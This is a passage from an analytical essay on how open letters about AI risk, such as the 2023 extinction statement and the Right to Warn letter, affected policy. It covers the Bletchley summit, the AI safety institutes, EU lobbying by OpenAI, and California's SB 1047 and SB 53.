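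The last rival explanation is advice and lobbying in London. OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened offices there in May, and the technology secretary had hosted a roundtable with AI leaders. In June, the government put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. He had argued in a Financial Times essay in April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Britain also had a commercial motive. Sunak said openly in October that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment. But claims about companies' influence should meet the same standard of evidence as claims about campaigners' influence. A meeting with the prime minister is evidence of access, and nothing in the official record shows who persuaded whom.

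The statement probably changed what leaders said more than what they set up. Without it, Sunak would very likely still have had a taskforce, and some kind of international meeting on AI was already coming. But he and von der Leyen would have found it much harder to talk about extinction in major speeches, because they would have had no single sentence to quote and no eminent signatories to attribute it to.

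### Little sign of public pressure

A statement might also work by alarming voters, who then press their representatives. A poll taken just after the extinction statement gives some idea of whether this happened. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to American adults recruited through Prolific, an online survey service. It had 2,407 respondents after excluding people who failed attention checks or did not finish. It estimated the views of all American adults by modelling how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state.

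An estimated 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The researchers also asked whether people supported or opposed it, varying which question came first, and found that 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of them agreed too. The sample came from the internet, so it could not represent adults who are almost never online, though weighting the answers by how often people used the internet made little difference.

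These numbers would reassure a politician who wanted to quote the statement, but they are weaker evidence of support for policy. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may not back particular measures to act on it. The agreement also wasn't very deep. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, people gave an average of 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. In April, when the same researchers offered verbal categories, an estimated 66% of the public thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". The public could therefore be made to look terrified or indifferent, depending on which result a newspaper quoted.

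Daily worry is a more useful measure of the statement's effect, because the researchers asked about it in both April and June, before and after the statement. In April, 72% of the population worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects, compared with 68% in June. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% would mean no difference. Hinton's resignation and six more weeks of news about chatbots may also have contributed to that small shift. If the statement influenced governments, it can hardly have done so by frightening the American public, and must have worked mainly on officials and journalists.

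### The institutes and their new names

In an account published by UK Parliament, British ministers counted two lasting products among the summit's achievements, the AI Safety Institute and a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by Bengio. Bengio, one of the statement's first signers, thus went on to lead the international assessment of the danger he had warned about. The report carried out Sunak's October proposal and resembled von der Leyen's panel, though its job was much narrower than that of the climate body that inspired them both.

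The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Governments also agreed to link their safety institutes in an international network. These steps reach the fourth level, commitment, and the British government also built the institute it had promised.

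The political language did not last as well. In February 2025 Britain's next government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had promised an institute that covered everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". The change therefore dropped the milder risks, while the institute kept testing for some of the gravest. The government now justified that work on grounds of national security and talked much less about humanity's survival.

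The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Center would still evaluate models for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, but it would also serve as the industry's main contact in government and defend American companies against foreign rules the department considered burdensome. Donald Trump had already revoked the one binding measure of the period, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

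The institutes thus lasted longer than the consensus that had produced them, partly because testing models for weapons risks appeals to governments that dismiss talk of extinction. The extinction statement did little to protect the institutes. Its signers had never asked for one, so politicians could weaken an institute without breaking a promise to them.

### Did fear of losing control drive policy?

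Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, interpret these events much more confidently. They use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to argue that a ban on developing superintelligence could serve a state's interest. In their model, two rival states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing gets a state there faster, but if a racing state gets there first, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states.

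Everything depends on how bad the states think that catastrophe would be. If the rival is pausing, the leading state also does better to pause when

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

Here C is how bad losing control would be, measured against a safe victory worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing does no harm) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe is s, set at 0.85. P is the leader's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and σ is uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6, meaning each state would have to think catastrophe at least that many times as bad as a safe victory is good. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold drops to about 0.8.

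Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the pause letter, the extinction statement and opinion polls, followed by Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes. In their view, the expert warnings "triggered rapid political action", and these events show that this perception is "a concrete driver of state policy".

The dates fit, but the seven researchers do not test any other cause. They leave out Sunak's meeting of 24 May, the existing taskforce and the commercial motives. They also describe "institutional buildout by 2025" without mentioning that in the same year both institutes were renamed and the executive order was revoked. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That is a reason to check the rival explanations, though it doesn't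 make the researchers wrong.

Another difficulty is that, in the model, a pause becomes attractive only when C is high relative to the winner's advantage. A government can become more afraid of losing control and more afraid of losing the race at the same time. In his October speech, Sunak warned about extinction and also promoted Britain as the best place in Europe to raise capital for AI. To show that states were moving towards a moratorium, one would need evidence that their fear of losing control was growing faster than their fear of losing the race. An institute that tests models without stopping anyone from building them is not evidence of that.

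Roussel and colleagues suggest that later work could add a third choice, in which a state puts more effort into safety while continuing development. This fairly describes what Britain and the United States did in 2023.

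## The charge that extinction warnings serve the AI industry

Sunak argued that people should take the danger of extinction seriously because the companies building AI were warning about it. His argument is appealing because a company seems to have nothing to gain by calling its own product deadly, but critics think the AI companies gained a great deal. If the critics are right, officials should have given less weight to the AI companies' signatures, which impressed Sunak most.

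In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list ways that talk of extinction could help an AI company. It could make the technology look powerful, attract staff and investors, give executives more say over regulation, burden smaller rivals with red tape, and distract officials from awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. They present these benefits as fact in one passage, but in another they list whether companies benefit at all as a point of disagreement.

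The charge of industry hype combines three claims: that the warnings advertise the product, that they steer regulation towards rules that suit large companies, and that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Critics often make all three at once, but each needs different evidence. None of them is evidence about whether AI could cause extinction, since a true warning can also be good for business.

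### Warnings as advertising

In June 2023 Timnit Gebru, whose research the pause letter had cited, questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then begun warning of its dangers. She saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The paper also describes a *Nature* editorial from that month, which argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment by fuelling a race between nations.

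The claim that extinction warnings work as advertising rests on two premises. The first is that AI companies sell capability, so a company that says its product might overpower humanity is close to boasting. The second is that investors, customers or recruits respond with money or effort they would not otherwise have given.

Other industries have played down the dangers of their products. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making in Europe, makes this comparison in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Kayser-Bril recalls that American cigarette executives decided in 1953 to answer bad news about smoking by asking for more research, and that the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril concludes that AI executives have found a radically new strategy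 in playing up the risk. Swoboda and colleagues also mention tobacco and energy, but they argue that because executives normally play risks down, it is odd to assume that playing them up is good for sales.

AI may be an exception. The danger of cigarettes makes them a worse product, but a program capable of outwitting humanity also sounds capable of useful work such as accounting. This makes the claim that extinction warnings serve the industry plausible, but establishing it would require company documents that plan the warnings as marketing, investors who cite the danger as a reason to invest, or a rise in funding that nothing else explains.

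Investment in generative AI grew to nearly eight times its 2022 level, reaching $25.2 billion, according to AI Index figures that Swoboda and colleagues quote. They find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They are not neutral, because one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. But they are probably right, since ChatGPT came out months before either letter and investors could try it.

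Fear has also become a problem for the companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2026 post in which Altman called fear and anxiety about AI "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". This doesn't refute the charge, since an executive could have welcomed alarm in 2023 and regretted it later. But the charge remains a guess about motives, because nobody has produced evidence to support it.

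### Rules that suit large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences rules, or the officials who enforce them, to serve its own interests. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson accused OpenAI of attempting this on 24 May 2023, the day Altman spoke in Munich and six days before the extinction statement. Altman and two colleagues had just proposed international controls on superintelligence. They added that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without burdens such as licences or audits.

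Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, argued that OpenAI was asking governments for two things. The first was help cornering the market, because a heavy burden on every leading developer would hurt the one already ahead least. Bryson compared this to digging a "moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. The second was to leave ordinary AI products alone, with nobody checking whether their makers followed good practice or hired qualified staff.

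The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. An exemption below the threshold would spare small companies and open-source projects, which weakens the claim that the rules are meant to get rid of them. The rules would stop only rivals that were about to catch up. But the exemption would also cover any OpenAI product below the threshold, at a time when the European Union was about to regulate such products.

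The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who opposes most regulation of AI, made a similar accusation. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) quotes him as saying that the rules sought by people worried about extinction could "form a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors". He and Bryson agreed about who would benefit from such rules, but Bryson wanted governments to regulate ordinary products, while Andreessen wanted them to leave start-ups alone.

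For the claim to hold, the companies must have asked for rules that favoured them, the talk of extinction must have helped them get those rules, and governments must have supplied them. The first of these is easiest to check, because European officials kept records of their dealings with OpenAI. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, obtained them through freedom of information requests. With the company's public remarks, they give this sequence:

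- *June 2022.* OpenAI staff met European Commission officials and worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.
- *September 2022.* OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. It said that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", asked them to drop an amendment covering AI that generates text or images people could mistake for human work, and sought exemptions for some uses in education and employment.
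- *16 May 2023.* Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to take the licence away.
- *24 May.* Altman said that the draft AI Act "would be overregulating". OpenAI would try to comply, but if it could not, "we will cease operations" in Europe.
- *26 May.* Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that in the meantime Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, had replied that Europe's rules "cannot be bargained".
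- *30 May.* The extinction statement came out with Altman's signature.
- *14 June.* The European Parliament approved a version of the Act without the amendment OpenAI disliked and without wording that made general-purpose systems inherently high risk.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for something similar. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that use a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose, rather than on those that build it. Since the builders are often larger, this is the clearest case of big companies asking for rules that would shift the burden to smaller ones.

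Parliament put "foundation models" in a separate category with fewer duties than high-risk systems, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether the training data included copyrighted work. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category. Twelve members of the Parliament had promised such rules in their reply to the pause letter. The letter's organisers could call the category a success because it was stricter than having no special rules for these models. OpenAI, which they wanted to restrain, could also call it a success because the models were not all classed as high risk.

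Altman's behaviour that May looks hypocritical, but it may have been sincere. Someone who wanted to escape regulation would ask for strict control of future systems and light rules for current products, but so would someone who believed that the serious danger lay in future systems. To distinguish the two motives, one would look at the company's position on a binding rule for its own most powerful models once a legislature has drafted one, as California's did in 2024.

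The records do not support the idea that extinction warnings won these concessions. OpenAI sent its paper more than eight months before the statement, and its argument was close to the opposite of a warning. OpenAI described its existing precautions as "industry-leading" and suggested that they should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk class. According to a Commission source, officials left the 2022 meeting thinking OpenAI, like other big technology companies, feared overregulation that could hurt innovation.

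Later lobbying followed the same pattern. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, reported that in March 2025 OpenAI cited competition from China as its reason to escape copyright rules and state bills on AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, examined the industry's interference with regulation more widely. The dominant narratives they found were that regulation "stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Birhane and her colleagues are severe critics of the companies, and would have had every reason to say so if extinction were the industry's main argument.

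Extinction warnings could also benefit AI companies more indirectly, by changing what officials think the problem is, even if the companies never use the warnings in lobbying meetings. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence, and 15 named agenda setting as a channel. The experts worried about having no regulation or weak regulation, but also about regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. The interviews record experts' judgements and do not measure the companies' influence.

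The best example comes from Kayser-Bril: von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in September 2023, praised the "voluntary rules" of American AI companies a few seconds later, and afterwards pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence of events no more proves industry influence than it would prove a letter's influence. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned it in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely saw the power of the story and pushed ahead.

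Sunak's October speech also paired the extinction warning with a refusal to rush into regulation. The industry benefits when leaders can sound serious about the risk without regulating companies, though less than it would from rules that keep out competitors. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman asked for, so a company that wanted to use the warning to shut out competitors did not get the law it needed.

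### Signers with nothing to sell

The usual reply to both claims is that most of the people who signed had no AI company to promote. Swoboda and colleagues point to the academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society on the list. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Kayser-Bril wrongly attributes the May 2023 statement to "the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic", which makes it look like a commercial exercise by leaving out everyone without a commercial interest. A non-profit group published the statement, and scientists headed the list of signatories.

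The month Hinton resigned from Google, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that his alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. Google had pushed Whittaker out in 2019, partly for organising staff against a military contract. Both evidently meant what they said, but their sacrifices don't show which danger deserves more attention.

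The reply therefore answers the accusation of bad faith but not the claim that companies benefit. Bristow and colleagues argue that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to. Hinton's signature is stronger evidence of sincere concern than Altman's, but the sentence they both signed could help OpenAI whoever else signed it.

### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

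Whittaker made this third claim in the week after the extinction statement. In an interview that Malay Mail (2023) published, Whittaker said that predictions of doom overshadowed harms that researchers had carefully documented for years, such as racial bias in facial recognition. Whittaker thought that meaningful regulation would come from demands by the people most at risk, and that the technology industry had too much influence over current efforts. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *AI Isn't Omnipotent. It's Janky* that talk of extinction distracts from what really scares the companies, which is "regulation today."

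The claim has remained popular. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting a future apocalypse. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists harms that the dramatic warnings obscure, including strain on electricity grids, water depletion and the exploitation of workers. It also argues that casting AI as an unprecedented threat gives industry insiders authority at the expense of democratic debate.

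All these versions depend on the idea that more attention for one danger leaves less for another, which is not obvious. Someone who reads that AI might end civilisation could lose interest in biased hiring software, or could start to wonder what else is wrong with AI. The idea is more plausible for a minister, who has only so many hours in a week, than for members of the public, who can worry about many things at once.

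Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, each group on a different topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

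Everyone then rated AI's risks and benefits. In the first experiment, participants rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. In the third, they asked about all three. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

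| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
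| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, the effects on immediate risks should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is significant. The seventh, the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missed significance. A defender of the distraction claim could fairly cite it, but it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. That experiment included no British respondents, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible. Whatever people had read, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

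The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, but participants read five headlines once, and three years of front pages might affect people differently. The experiments also did not observe officials. Hoes stated the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

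### A poor message for a mass movement

A later study suggests that extinction warnings barely hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important.

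Jobs scored highest of the topics, and children also scored very high. Existential risk came last overall and reached only fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. Google searches for "AI extinction" were also extremely low, even at their peak when the 2023 statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

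The four researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, and they consider the danger of extinction real. They did not want to find that their own side's central warning was unpopular, though they do favour a strategy built on everyday harms. They acknowledge that they tested few messages and that search data are a rough measure of public concern. Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less effort than writing to a senator.

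If extinction warnings don't lead the public to search for "AI regulation", they are unlikely to be diverting public concern from biased software. But Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. The question is then whether the warnings divert the concern of officials, which was Whittaker and Kak's original worry.

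The evidence on whether extinction warnings distract officials from other harms is thin and mixed. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered harms to society such as threats to democracy and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Biden's executive order, issued the same week, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes the following year. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose between the two.

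Britain later made such a choice when its renamed institute stopped working on bias and kept its work on extreme dangers. But ministers gave national security as the reason, so this is weak evidence that the 2023 warnings displaced work on bias. Settling Whittaker's version of the claim would require measuring how officials divided their time before and after the warnings, which nobody has done.

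## Letters for and against a law: California, 2024–2025

The effect of letters about AI became easier to test in 2024, when California's legislature drafted a law that people could ask the governor to sign or veto. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. It would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and cyber-attacks on public infrastructure. It would have affected far more than one state, because California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies by its governor's count.

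That June, a small group of AI company employees published a letter on their freedom to speak about dangers they saw at work. They did not mention SB 1047, but their effect on the bill is easier to trace than that of most people who wrote about it.

### The Right to Warn letter

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signers feared were not yet regulated. They asked advanced AI companies to accept four principles:

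- A company would not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish critics by withholding financial benefits they had already earned.
- It would give current and former employees an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- It would also let them raise concerns with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

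Thirteen current and former employees signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who signed the letter, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when leaving OpenAI, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The letter was more precise than its predecessors. Margaret Mitchell, who had complained in 2023 that the pause letter was unclear, did not find this one "particularly wishy-washy", according to Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI*.

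The letter's four demands were all addressed to companies, and its signers did not ask for a law, but California's legislators used the letter to argue for one.

### A committee that quoted the letters

On 18 June 2024, two weeks after the letter came out, SB 1047 reached the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the State Assembly, California's lower house. The committee's staff analysis for the hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with the letter's first three paragraphs. It repeats the signers' complaint that companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks, and explains that the bill "seeks to strengthen those obligations". Later it quotes the central demand of the pause letter and the whole extinction statement, and names famous signers. Sunak and von der Leyen had quoted the extinction statement in speeches, but here officials used three letters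 to make a written case for a particular bill.

Still, Wiener had introduced the bill four months before the Right to Warn letter, and the State Senate had already passed it 32–1 in May. The letter therefore can't have prompted the bill, though it may have prompted a change made that summer.

The June draft let employees tell the attorney general that a developer was breaking the new law. By August, the bill also let them report any model capable of causing critical harm, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). This closed the gap the signers had complained about between what is dangerous and what is illegal. The Markup traces the expansion to a recommendation by the privacy committee, whose analysis began with the letter.

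The protections had other possible causes. The news site Vox had already reported that OpenAI made departing staff choose between a non-disparagement agreement and their stock, and California had already passed a law letting workers discuss harassment and discrimination despite such agreements. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled. She could have learned that from the letter, the press or both. The influence of the letter is hard to separate from that of the press coverage, since Kokotajlo was central to both, but the letter probably deserves some of the credit because officials quoted it and then fixed the specific problem it described.

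### What each side could offer or threaten

Most of the letters about SB 1047 came in the summer and autumn. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill in August. In early September, while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting it, as Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported. Hollywood actors also urged Newsom to sign.

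Opponents were just as active. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by the startup incubator Y Combinator, warning that vague language could "kill California tech". Three Democratic members of Congress from the region, Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, opposed the bill. In an open letter quoted by KQED, Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, was the best-known academic against it.

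OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter, although Altman had asked Congress in May 2023 to license the most powerful AI systems. The bill was milder than that. According to the committee's analysis, it created no licensing regime and would not ban models for exceeding a certain size. OpenAI argued that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California, Fortune (2024) reported. This was arguably consistent, since Altman had asked for a federal agency. But Congress wasn't close to creating one, so in practice OpenAI was opposing a binding rule that might soon pass in favour of one that might never exist. This makes it somewhat more likely, but not certain, that the company wanted to avoid regulation.

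The two sides had very different things to bargain with. Companies could threaten to take jobs and investment elsewhere. The threat may have been empty. Wiener recalled that technology companies had said everyone would leave over California's 2018 privacy law, which the state passed without an exodus. But a governor might not want to test a threat even if he thought it was probably a bluff. Companies could also offer to stop fighting. Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener made several changes, including scrapping a proposed new state division for frontier models, and Wiener said he was open to that. The members of Congress could offer a Democratic governor political cover for a veto, because he could point out that Pelosi opposed the bill too.

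Supporters offered expertise, inside knowledge and fame, but Newsom could ignore all three without much harm to himself. Unlike Berg and his co-signers, they could not halt the work themselves, because even the employees among them did not decide what their companies built. The supporters also couldn't show that experts agreed. Newsom had heard from both Hinton and Li, so he could follow an eminent AI scientist whichever way he decided.

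### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His message to the State Senate gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It ignored how people used a system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.
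- Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He did not mention any letter. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that the state had to leave the matter to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". But he put the count of 32 leading companies near the top of the message, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that drives progress, which was the concern of Meta, Google and the startup founders.

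Newsom had made similar remarks before most of the opponents' letters arrived. At a symposium on generative AI in May, he said it was important to respond to inventors like Hinton who wanted regulation, but he also warned that California could end up in a perilous position if it were to "over regulate" and "chase a shiny object". The letters from companies and from Pelosi more likely made it easier for him to act on an existing inclination than changed his mind.

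The first two reasons are hard to reconcile, since one is that the bill covers too little and the other is that it covers too much. Senator Wiener's office made a similar complaint in its response to the veto. One might expect such reasons from a politician trying to answer both groups of letter writers. Newsom accepted the supporters' premise that the danger was real and government should act early, but gave the opponents the outcome they had asked for.

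Both sides had letters, but opponents had the easier task. Supporters needed a majority in both houses and the governor's signature, so opponents could lose every vote in the legislature and still win by persuading Newsom. The disagreement among scientists also gave him a respectable way to postpone the question by consulting experts of his own. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he announced their appointment on the day of the veto. Fei-Fei Li was one of the group's three leaders.

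### What survived in SB 53

The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener put several of its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 53, as published in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), with the June 2024 draft of SB 1047. Wiener changed some details of that draft before the final vote. The threshold of 10^26 operations refers to the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model.

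| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against critical harm, before training starts | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own plan |
| Dangerous models | No use or release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
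| Emergency shutdown | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Dropped; developers must disclose how far outsiders helped to assess risks |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None; existing state offices do the work |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
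| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but only some employees |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Created | A group plans it, if the state provides money |

SB 53 covers most of the same subjects as SB 1047 but gives the state no power over what companies can release. Developers must publish a plan and follow it, but they decide what it contains. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under the 2024 draft, a company that had spent $100 million on computing for a new model could have faced a first fine of at least $10 million.

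When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computation threshold and adds a revenue test that spares smaller developers from most of its duties. It also leaves out the small, specialised models he had warned about. He may have thought a narrow threshold mattered less in a law about transparency. Still, the comparison suggests he objected more to how much SB 1047 required of developers than to which developers it covered.

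### Letters or bargaining?

Official records of SB 53 credit the law mainly to the veto and the expert group. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) includes Wiener's account of drawing on the group's report, and a long argument in which the bill's sponsors match its provisions to the report's recommendations. The analysis cites no open letter, although the privacy committee had quoted three the year before. Wiener also told a committee that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration" on amendments, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. This is ordinary legislative bargaining, in which a senator shapes a bill to what the governor will accept.

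The objections in opponents' 2024 letters match fairly closely what was dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. Opponents had objected to the testing requirements, the liability and the burden on people who release open-source AI models, and Anthropic had wanted the new state division removed. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on release and no new regulator. The Markup noted at the time that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about whistleblowers in their lengthy letters, and SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections.

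The votes fit this explanation. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, before the expert group issued the report from which Wiener took the transparency rules. When the fuller bill came back in September, the Senate passed it by 29–8, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The Senate analysis lists eight organisations as opponents, all business or trade associations.

This doesn't prove that companies' letters caused the changes, because the same companies could lobby in private, and Newsom's office may have reached similar views independently. The letters in favour plausibly contributed to SB 53, though the record contains no direct evidence of this. They helped to make SB 1047 prominent, and a governor who vetoes a prominent bill while insisting that the danger is real has to offer something in its place. If the bill had died quietly in committee, Newsom would have had less reason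 to appoint the group that provided the basis for SB 53.

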